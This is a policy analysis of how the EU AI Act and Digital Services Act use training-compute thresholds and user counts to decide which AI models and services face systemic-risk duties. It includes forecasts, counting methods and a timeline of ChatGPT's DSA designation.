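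Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter". A company whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions could start at the threshold, provided the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Tonnage has a similar role in REACH.

### How well compute predicts ability

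Training compute predicts some things about a model much better than others. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute clearly had lower loss. Compute correlates less strongly with average performance across many tasks, but still well enough to forecast results on existing tests. Erben and colleagues do not consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on a single task.

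Training compute is an awkward measure for a safety law because the dangers that worry regulators often come from particular skills, such as breaking into computer networks. Results on a standard set of school mathematics problems show how quickly the compute needed for one skill can fall. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80% of the problems right. Researchers then raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by adding about 2% to its original training compute. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Small models still seemed worse at reasoning across different subjects, so compute may be a better guide to how broad a model's abilities are than to any one of them.

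Erben and colleagues write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get more out of later training. But they see no sign that developers have stopped scaling up and now rely on cheap improvements to old models, a shift they think would make compute thresholds entirely ineffective. Ansari goes further and calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", though he draws on earlier work and presents no new measurements. He still thinks compute thresholds are useful for a first screening.

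The oldest objection to training-compute thresholds is that better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Heim and Koessler reply that this happens gradually, and Erben and colleagues add that companies have tended to use the freed computation to train larger models. How a regulator should respond depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous skill would have to fall over time, taking in more and more harmless models, while one meant to identify the most advanced models would have to rise.

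Erben and colleagues prefer to identify the most advanced models. They recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a review twice a year and a focus on the top 10 to 20 models. For smaller models that later acquire the same skills, they rely on the Commission's power to designate a model individually. But the Commission would first have to know that such a model was dangerous, and finding that out is the reason for having a trigger.

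Another objection is that the same amount of compute can produce different risks in models that handle different kinds of data. A video generator might take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and still be unable to write malicious code, while a much smaller model for designing proteins might be dangerous. Executive Order 14110 accounted for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU uses the same threshold for all general-purpose models, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) finds it unclear whether image and video generators belong to that category. It is also harder to check how well compute predicts the abilities of these generators. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, found no standard tests for leading image and video models and had to judge them by user preferences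 and their developers' computing resources.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a more direct way around the threshold. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train, and it generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student model with 10 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the tokens takes another 8 × 10^24. The Commission does not count the parent's training, so the student's total is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold of 10^25, even though the student learned everything from a model trained with ten times that amount.

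This accounting rule leaves out the parent model's training compute, which probably contributed most to the student model's capabilities. There are decent reasons for this. Nobody knows how to work out what share of the parent's training ended up in the student. One public dataset that Erben and colleagues describe drew on 17 different models, many from companies that do not disclose their compute. The parent may well be subject to the law itself.

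Developers can also move computation from training to inference, because a model may find a better answer if it reasons at length or tries a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation to answer. If the real effect is anywhere near that large, training compute is off by a factor of about 100 as a proxy for capability.

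Erben and colleagues answer that downstream companies adopt these techniques, so a threshold for developers need not cover them. That argument addresses who should be responsible, but it does not make compute a better predictor. It also fits poorly with their own example, o1, because OpenAI itself designed the model to reason at length before answering. Heim and Koessler suggest testing models above the threshold with such enhancements in place, which is a better answer but leaves the problem unsolved for models below it.

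### How many models the thresholds capture

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total computation the world will use for AI and assumed that it grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4, which another researcher forecast, and 6.3, which they found for training compute between 2017 and 2023. They then assumed that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

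Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of training compute. The largest run could take from 5% to 50% of a year's total. Finally, they drew models at random in each size range until that range's share of the compute was used up, and counted how many models were above each threshold.

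| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models that the law would cover differs somewhat from these figures. Some companies will not offer their models in the EU, which would lower the count. But the forecast rests on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so it leaves out obscure ones, and it also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model enough to take on duties of their own. Erben and colleagues used a different method to extrapolate from Epoch AI's data and got anything from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026, a range too wide to be much help to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire.

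Actual counts are uncertain too, because many developers do not publish their compute. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a count made when Google's Veo 2 video generator was still recent. The number is almost certainly higher now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. But a developer could not be sure of its own duties without knowing what its competitors were training, and Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might time their announcements to move the threshold. REACH avoids this problem by counting each company's tonnage separately.

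A fixed FLOP threshold also becomes outdated in a way that a fixed tonnage does not. A tonne of solvent means roughly the same exposure in 2026 as in 2006 if its uses stay the same, but each year 10^25 FLOP costs less and trains a more capable model. The compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so raising the threshold tenfold, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would offset only about a year and a half of growth. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would capture 81 models at the end of 2028, nearly three times as many as the 10^25 threshold did in April 2025.

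## User numbers in the EU AI Act, and how they could be counted

The AI Act's second route to systemic-risk status could cover a model that is trained with relatively little compute but very widely used. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second route, Article 51(1)(b), applies if the European Commission decides that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

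Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account. Criteria (a) to (e) cover the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on tests. The last two criteria concern users:

- Criterion (f) is "whether it has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". The Commission must presume such an impact once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" established in the EU.
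- Criterion (g) is "the number of registered end-users". The annex gives no figure for it.

### What happens at 10,000 business users

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the compute threshold, and 12,000 businesses in the EU register to use it. The Commission then presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market. It must still consider the other six criteria, and it may conclude that the model does not pose a systemic risk, or make no decision. The developer has none of the extra duties until the Commission designates the model.

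The 10,000 figure is therefore one input to a decision that the Commission is free not to take. No duty applies when a model passes it, so it is not a trigger in the full sense. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, developers must notify the Commission only under the capability route, so nobody has to report that a model has reached 10,000 business customers. Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, as Martino Lena (2026) describes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, but it would first need some reason to ask about a particular model.

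Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give new and detailed reasons. A large fall in the number of users might be one such reason. The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, so it could probably set a threshold for the number of end users without a new law.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under this route. The first enforcement test of the rules on models arose from incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In its FAQ, the Commission lists the number of users as a possible ground for designation and promises to clarify how it will classify models.

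### Where the figures came from

The user figures date from October 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act. Spain, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, suggested three tiers of duties in a note of 17 October, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Every developer of a foundation model, roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose model, would have to document and evaluate it. Developers of "very capable" models, identified by their training compute, would also have to accept outside testing and independent checks.

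The remaining tier was for "GPAI systems at scale", meaning general-purpose AI products with many users. A product would enter this tier at 10,000 registered business users (developers, according to the note) or 45 million registered end users. Both numbers were in square brackets, the usual sign that negotiators have not settled them. The company would have to let approved outsiders look for weaknesses in the product, and set up a system for assessing and reducing risks. It could ask for an exemption by showing that its product did not pose the risks that come with wide adoption.

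The presidency argued that wide adoption may bring higher risks, but it gave no estimate of the risk at either figure. The same two figures appear in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, writes that the eventual agreement on AI models drew on that law and the Digital Services Act. The negotiators may simply have borrowed figures that EU governments had already accepted.

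Companies disliked the tier. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) recommended rejecting it and warned that the proposed thresholds might not be the best proxies for risk. Google had an interest in avoiding the tier, since many of its products have very large numbers of users. A statement published by Hub France IA (2024), a French AI industry association, accepted tiers in principle but objected that the proposed ones did not fit the Act's risk-based approach well enough.

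By 28 November the presidency had dropped the tier for products and applied the 10,000 figure to models. Its new draft (Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as the October note) made reach alone enough to classify a model. The developer would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10,000 business users, and could then have argued that its model posed no systemic risk. The draft also set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the final value.

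Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Kutterer, relying on a leaked draft from 7 December, describes reach as a factor the Commission may consider, with no threshold for end users.

| Text | What it counts | Figures | Effect of reaching the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note of 17 October 2023 | Users of an AI product | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | Duties apply unless the company obtains an exemption |
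| Draft of 28 November 2023 | Business users of a model | 10,000 | The developer must notify the Commission, and duties apply unless it shows that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Final AI Act | Business users and end users of a model | 10,000 business users; no figure for end users | The Commission presumes a high market impact when it considers designation |

In less than two months, a market-volume trigger became one consideration among seven. The Act still seems to contain some of the November wording. Article 51(1)(b) refers to an impact equivalent to what is set out in point (a), but point (a) mentions only capabilities. In the November draft, the matching clause referred back to two points, one on capabilities and one on market impact due to reach. The negotiators deleted the point on reach but kept the word "impact".

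### Can reach alone justify a designation?

The leftover wording makes it unclear whether the Commission could designate a popular model that is not especially capable. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, suggest that it could. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". The Commission's *Recital 111* page goes further, stating that a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the same sentence begins by saying that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

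Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Reach appears only as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, so the definition has more legal weight than the recitals.

In their legal analysis *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient. The scope of the Act's definition depends on how the word "specific" is read. If it referred to whole categories of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, the definition might exclude most risks, because older models pose some risk in the same categories. If it covered any ability that advanced models have, such as writing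 text, the definition would include a much broader range of problems. They choose a reading between these, in which a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. They would prefer a broader law, but they think this is what the current one means.

For example, an older chatbot with 30 million users might give politically slanted answers. On this reading, the risk is not systemic if the newest models are about equally slanted, no matter how many people use the chatbot.

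Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue the opposing case, that the Act allows reach to count, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their main concern is bias, which can do widespread harm without advanced capabilities. The "or" in Article 51(1)(b) supports their reading of the Act, as does the Commission's explanation, in its answers to common questions, that designation is meant to capture models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced ones.

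The user criteria seem legally safest to apply to a model that is nearly as capable as the most advanced ones but took less compute to train, such as a small model trained on the outputs of a large one. If the Commission designated a weak but popular model, it would be relying on the recitals and a word left over from an earlier draft, and the developer would have a decent argument for overturning the decision.

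Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem". The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if its users and risks stay the same. They recommend separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to regulate. Lawmakers could then say openly that they were using a compute threshold or a company's size to limit the burden, without implying that other models pose no systemic risk.

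### Who counts as a user

Even if the law clearly allowed the Commission to designate a model because of its reach, someone would have to count the users, and the annex does not explain how. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, meaning they give it an input and it responds. This includes people who type into a chatbot, programmers whose software sends requests to the model, and employees who upload documents for it to analyse.

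Röttger and colleagues do not count people who only encounter an AI system's results, such as those who read an AI-written article, see posts that an AI system selected, or receive an automated decision. They exclude this indirect exposure because counting it would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model, and the number could not be used to distinguish one model from another.

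This choice means that reach covers only part of exposure. Suppose 50 bank employees use a model to assess two million loan applications. The model's reach at the bank is 50, but its mistakes could affect two million people. Measurements of chemical exposure don't have this limit. Nazaroff and colleagues used urine samples, in which bisphenol A could be detected whether or not people knew it was in their food.

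The definition also does not account for where people use a model, so a thousand surgeons count the same as a thousand people writing poems. Röttger and colleagues recognise that a model may pose systemic risks in hospitals, financial systems or critical infrastructure, but they leave this out of their measure.

### Counting users by how they get access

The study proposes a separate count for each way of using a model:

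- **Registered users of a website or app:** the number of accounts that send more than N requests to the model within a period T.
- **Unregistered users:** the number of different IP addresses, the numerical addresses of internet connections, that send more than N requests within T.
- **API customers:** the number of accounts that send more than N requests through the API within T.

Röttger and colleagues suggest one month for T. They do not choose a value for N, but they think it should be higher than one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. If N were 5, someone would have to send at least six questions in March to count as a user for that month.

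The count of registered users is the most accurate, because one account usually belongs to one person. Counting IP addresses is less reliable, because it overcounts people who use several, for example at home and on a phone, and undercounts people who share one, for example in an office. Companies can fairly easily limit all three counts to people in the EU, and Röttger and colleagues think most companies already collect the data.

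Counting API users takes more care. Counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, would be misleading because one customer can create many keys, and a key is not tied to a particular model. Counting requests would mostly measure how busy each customer's software is. Counting accounts is better, but the figure can still be far too low because a company may use one account to run an app for millions of people, and the model's developer sees only the account. Röttger and colleagues say the shortfall is hard to quantify and may at times be substantial.

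### Why the study rejects downloads and surveys

Outsiders can get some idea of a model's popularity from its downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and from internet searches and social media mentions. Röttger and colleagues reject all such measures because none of them shows how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. A thousand downloads might lead to a thousand abandoned experiments or to one product with ten million users. Models that a developer keeps on its own servers have no downloads, and a model's supporters could easily inflate its social media mentions.

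The regulator could instead ask a representative sample of Europeans which models they use. But many people know only the name of the product, such as ChatGPT, and not which model or version answers them. The regulator would also have to repeat a large survey regularly, perhaps every month, to notice when a model gained or lost enough users to cross the threshold.

These are good reasons not to base a legal threshold on surveys, but weaker reasons not to run surveys at all. A survey is one of the few ways to check user numbers without relying on the companies, and Röttger and colleagues accept that it may give reasonable estimates for a product or a family of models. If a developer reported two million users in the EU and a survey suggested twenty million, the regulator would know to investigate.

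### Adding up the monthly reports

To correct the shortfall in API figures, Röttger and colleagues want reports from every company that gives people access to a model, whether or not it developed the model. They call these companies "providers", but the AI Act uses that word for the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, so "hosts" is a clearer name for the reporting companies. Hosts would include app makers that use another firm's model, cloud companies that run models for customers, and employers that offer a model to their staff.

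Each month, every host above a certain size would send the regulator a spreadsheet with one row per model and a column for each of the three counts. The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all hosts and compare the total with a threshold.

This system would have two main thresholds. One, a reporting threshold, would determine which hosts have to send figures. It would be based on how many people use any of a host's general-purpose models, because a company with few employees can still have many users. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users, which they think would require hundreds of hosts to report. A host that reached the threshold would have to keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below it.

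A trigger threshold would set how large a model's total must be to count towards systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues suggest it might be in the millions of users, so that it captures only the most popular models. They cannot give exact values because nobody knows how many hosts there are or how many people in the EU use each model. They propose starting to collect reports several months before setting the thresholds. The regulator could then choose a reporting threshold that covers, say, 90% of all use.

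Adding up reports across hosts avoids the problem that REACH has with several small importers of one substance. But a developer could no longer work out its own position, because it does not know how many people use its model through other companies. It would have to wait for the regulator's total. The determination would also come late, since the figures for March would not exist before April.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require these reports, and Röttger and colleagues leave the question open. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models puts duties on model providers, but many hosts only use models provided by others. Requiring monthly reports from hundreds of such hosts would probably take new legislation.

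### A worked example

Suppose a developer offers a model through its own chat website and through an API. In March it has 3 million registered users, 1 million unregistered users and 20,000 API accounts. One of the API accounts belongs to a company whose app has 5 million users. Assume that everyone is in the EU and sent enough requests to count, and that no other API customer runs an app large enough to report.

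| Group | Developer's own count | Regulator's total |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users of the chat website | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Unregistered users of the chat website | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| API accounts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Users of the other company's app | not visible | 5,000,000 |
| Total | 4,020,000 | 9,020,000 |

The developer sees less than half of the total. If the threshold were 6 million, the developer would think its model was well below it, while the regulator's figure would be 50% above it.

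The regulator's total may also be too high, mainly because it counts people who use both the chat website and the app twice. It also counts the app company as an API customer, but that adds only one account. The true number of users could range from about 9 million, if no one uses both the website and the app, down to 5 million, if everyone who uses the website or the API also uses the app. The lower figure is below the threshold of 6 million.

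Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. That may be true today, but it depends on how many people use the same model through several products. If someone used one model in a chat window, in office software and in a shopping app, the regulator would count them three times. Hosts could prevent this by comparing their user lists, but that would mean sharing personal data with competitors.

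### Applying the 10,000 test

Criterion (f) leads to a different result because it counts businesses. If all 20,000 API accounts belong to businesses established in the EU, the developer has twice the 10,000 needed, and the Commission presumes a high market impact. If 60% belong to students, hobbyists and foreign companies, 8,000 are left and the presumption does not apply. The 4 million people who use the chat website count only if they registered as businesses.

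The app with 5 million users adds one to the count of business users. If the app company is established in the United States, it adds nothing, even though all its users are in the EU. A model that powers a single app with 40 million users could be 9,999 business users short of the figure. Occasional use by 10,000 small accountancy firms would be enough for a model to reach it. As a proxy for exposure, the number of business users has much the same weakness as tonnage.

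Criterion (g) could correct this by including end users, but it refers only to registered ones. The million people who use the website without an account fit neither criterion. The annex also does not make clear whether the developer's figure should include people who registered with the app company instead.

Criterion (f) depends on whether a developer has made the model available to 10,000 business users, not on whether they used it in a given month. A developer with 7,000 active business customers and another 5,000 that signed up but never sent a request may already meet the test. The study's method would leave out the inactive accounts. It also could not be used on its own to apply criterion (f), because none of its three counts separates businesses from private individuals. The Commission would need hosts to report an extra figure.

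### Open-weight copies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies without telling the developer. The Spanish presidency noticed this problem in October 2023. It called counting users "straight-forward" for systems offered through an API, but wrote that a method was still needed for those obtained from a "library", meaning a collection of downloadable software. The final annex contains no such method. It is also unclear who would count as a registered business user of a model that anyone can download without registering.

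Röttger and colleagues largely solve this by collecting the figures from hosts. If five cloud companies run copies of an open-weight model, each reports its own users and the regulator adds them up, so the developer does not have to trace the copies.

The count would still leave out small hosts. Suppose that large hosts serve 3 million users of an open-weight model, and 4,000 employers each run their own copy for 500 staff. If the reporting threshold is 1,000 users, none of those employers has to report. The regulator counts 3 million users when the true figure is 5 million.

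The study also leaves out individuals who run a model only for themselves, because it would be impractical to make them report and there are probably too few of them to affect a threshold in the millions. Their number may grow, however. If a phone maker installed a small model on every handset, millions of people could use it without sending a request to any server, and the company might have no record of how often they used it.

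Companies also modify open-weight models, and it is not obvious when a modified copy becomes a different model. If a model has 8 million users and half of them use modified versions, its reach could be 8 million or 4 million, depending on whether those versions count as different models. The Joint Research Centre commissioned a separate study on how to decide when a modified model counts as new.

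A designated developer would also have little control over how the model spreads or is used. It can evaluate the model and report on its risks, but it cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. A chemical company can at least stop shipping a substance before its tonnage reaches the next band.

### New versions every few months

Developers of closed models have a different problem, because they often replace one version with another. Röttger and colleagues want to count each model separately, and their example of a model is a single dated version of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. This can split a large audience into small ones. If 9 million people are spread evenly over three versions, each version has 3 million users, so none reaches a threshold of 6 million.

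Suppose instead that a developer moves all its users to a new version every three months. Its January version has 9 million users by the end of the month, and the Commission receives the reports in February. If the Commission then takes three months to hear the developer's arguments and decide, it designates the January version in May. By then all the users have been on the April version for a month, and the Commission has to start again with that version.

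The Commission's 2025 guidelines reduce this problem. They treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so an update that only adds further training would not reset the count. The provider would add up the users of all such versions, counting each account once. The count would restart only when the provider pre-trained a new model from scratch, which happens less often because it is expensive.

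Even then, if the developer of the chat website replaced its model with one from a new pre-training run, 4 million people might start using the new model on the first day, before the regulator had received any monthly reports. The developer could predict this, since it knows how many people use its website and when it plans to make the switch. A rule based on expected users could therefore take effect before release. It would work less well for a new product, whose developer may have little idea whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million.

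## User-count triggers already in force: the Digital Services Act, China and South Korea

Under the AI Act, user numbers are one of several factors the Commission weighs before it designates a model. They matter much more under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules are for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can designate a service that reaches this threshold as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine" and supervise it directly. Smaller services have fewer duties, which national authorities enforce.

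A designated service must assess its systemic risks every year, and again before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on them. "Systemic risk" is broader in the DSA than in the AI Act. It covers the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children, mental health and fundamental rights, and does not depend on comparison with the most advanced models. The service must also reduce these risks, pay for an independent audit each year, keep a public archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

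### ChatGPT passes 45 million

The DSA requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU, calculated over six months. OpenAI publishes a figure only for ChatGPT search, the chatbot's web search feature. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the two earliest figures, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives the latest.

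| Period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| Six months to 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| Six months to 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

The six-month average therefore passed 45 million between April and September 2025. It was 3.7 million short at the end of March and rose by 79 million over the next six months, so if growth was steady, it crossed the threshold in the first half of April.

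Nobody outside OpenAI could see this until the company published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission then began assessing whether the law applied, and was still doing so in April 2026, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, together with the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox.

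Sources disagree about when the extra duties begin. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the three services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, which is effectively the same. But MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), a summary of the official statement from the same morning, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) both give the end of November. That date cannot be right, because four months from 31 August is the end of December. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the first version of the press release. The Commission seems to have corrected at least one other detail, since PPC Land found the Irish regulator named as Reddit's supervisor and the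 current version names the Dutch one.

Taking the end of December as the deadline and early April 2025 as the crossing, the delay breaks down as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the threshold to publishing the figure | April to 22 October 2025 | about 6 months |
| Publishing the figure to designation | 22 October 2025 to 31 August 2026 | about 10 months |
| Designation to owing the duties | 31 August to end of December 2026 | 4 months |

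The total delay is nearly 21 months, and it is 15 months even if the average did not cross the threshold until the last day of September 2025. By the time the duties apply to OpenAI, ChatGPT search will have had more than four times the threshold number of users.

About half of the delay came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT. The Commission designated Reddit using a figure for the first half of 2026, two months after that period ended. It designated ChatGPT eleven months after the end of the first period above the threshold. The rest of the delay is built into the law. A service that crosses the threshold just after a reporting period begins can wait six months for the period to end, a few weeks for the figure and four months for the duties to apply, so even an immediate designation could leave a gap of around eleven months.

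OpenAI did have some duties in the meantime. The Commission and the company have both treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But OpenAI did not have to carry out the risk assessment, undergo the audit or give researchers access to data.

Little has happened in public since August. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November, shows no step on ChatGPT after the designation, and the Commission had not yet published the decision. Peers's list of court cases, updated on 18 October, includes no challenge by OpenAI to its designation.

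Any penalties would come much later. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products on its site. At that pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028, more than three years after it crossed the threshold.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

From October 2025, OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT's users was nearly three times the DSA threshold, but it was unclear whether the threshold applied to ChatGPT. The threshold covers only online platforms and online search engines, and the EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

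The DSA's categories are all types of intermediary, which pass on, temporarily store or host other people's information. An online platform, such as a social network, stores information its users provide and spreads it to the public, but a chatbot mostly writes its own text. The law professor Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT does not seem to fit any of the DSA's categories (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*).

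Supporters of designation relied on the definition in Article 3(j). To count as a search engine, a service must take people's queries, look in principle across the whole web, and give back what it finds, in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a written summary is one such format, so a search engine need not produce a list of links. It also pointed out that the Commission had looked at substance rather than formal labels when it fined the social network X in December 2025.

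That reading of "any format" is persuasive, but a search engine must also be an intermediary. The same article argued that ChatGPT meets this requirement because it hosts information when it stores users' feedback. That argument is weak because almost any website stores something about its users. If OpenAI contests the designation, its lawyers will probably challenge this argument first.

In its brief published reasoning, the Commission says ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the chatbot is like a search engine because it can send people to a website when they ask for one. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social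 network, such as Grok on X.

Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label might have suited OpenAI because platform law generally includes a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability for what its users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are someone else's content.

However, the search label may leave out a lot. In Stan's example, asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for, which is arguably riskier, may not.

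Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure that the coverage is so narrow. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and a designated service must also assess risks from its "related systems", which they think arguably include the chat function. If they are right, a count of search users has triggered duties that protect everyone who uses ChatGPT. Under the narrow reading, the duties protect only the search users who were counted, and most of what people do with the chatbot falls outside them. The unpublished decision may settle this, or the Commission may have to settle it through supervision.

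### Duties on a service, not a model

Under either reading, the duties apply to ChatGPT as a service, regardless of which model produces its answers. OpenAI can replace the model every few months without resetting the user count, which avoids the problem that frequent new versions cause when users are counted separately for each model. The risk assessment, however, has to keep up with a changing product. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) predicts that this will be harder for AI companies than for older platforms, because model updates and new features arrive quickly and there is little guidance.

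The DSA counts each service's users separately, so it misses people who use the same model in other products. Suppose ten companies each build an app on one model, and each app has 10 million users in the EU. The model reaches up to 100 million people, but none of the apps could be designated because each is far below the threshold of 45 million. The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose for the AI Act would add these users together. The DSA has no way to do this, and the apps may not even be platforms or search engines.

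A model can also come under the DSA without any count of its own users. X has been a designated platform since April 2023, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. The Commission did not have to count Grok's users, because X as a whole was over the threshold.

It is normal under the DSA to count the users of only one part of a product. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because its Channels feature had 51.7 million users, and it designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its private messages. This method works if the company can tell who uses which part. Much of the litigation over the DSA's user numbers concerns a company that could not separate its users in this way.

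### Disputes over the count

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers. Only the hosting makes it an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month, and the Commission counted all of them. Zalando counted around 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales. The threshold lies between the two figures, so whether the duties applied to Zalando depended on the counting method.

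In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains the reasoning. The law counts everyone exposed to the other sellers' information, including people who read a product's name or look at its photograph but buy nothing. When Zalando and another seller offered the same product, they shared a single page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not say which of its 83 million visitors had seen the other sellers' information, so the Commission was entitled to treat all of them as exposed.

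The ruling makes the company bear the consequences of missing data, much as REACH does by keeping unregistered substances off the market. It also gives companies near the threshold a good reason to keep better records. Zalando now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. If the Commission accepted the lower figure and it stayed below 45 million for a year, the company might leave the regime. Zalando has appealed, and it complained to heise online (*Classification as VLOP*) that companies apply the law inconsistently because there is no common method of counting.

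The complaint has some support in the Commission's own list. LinkedIn's entry gives 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. Because one person can make many visits, these figures don't show how many users LinkedIn has. Most entries are the companies' own figures, which the Commission publishes without endorsing their methods. The Commission determined Pornhub's figure itself and lists it only as "above 45" million.

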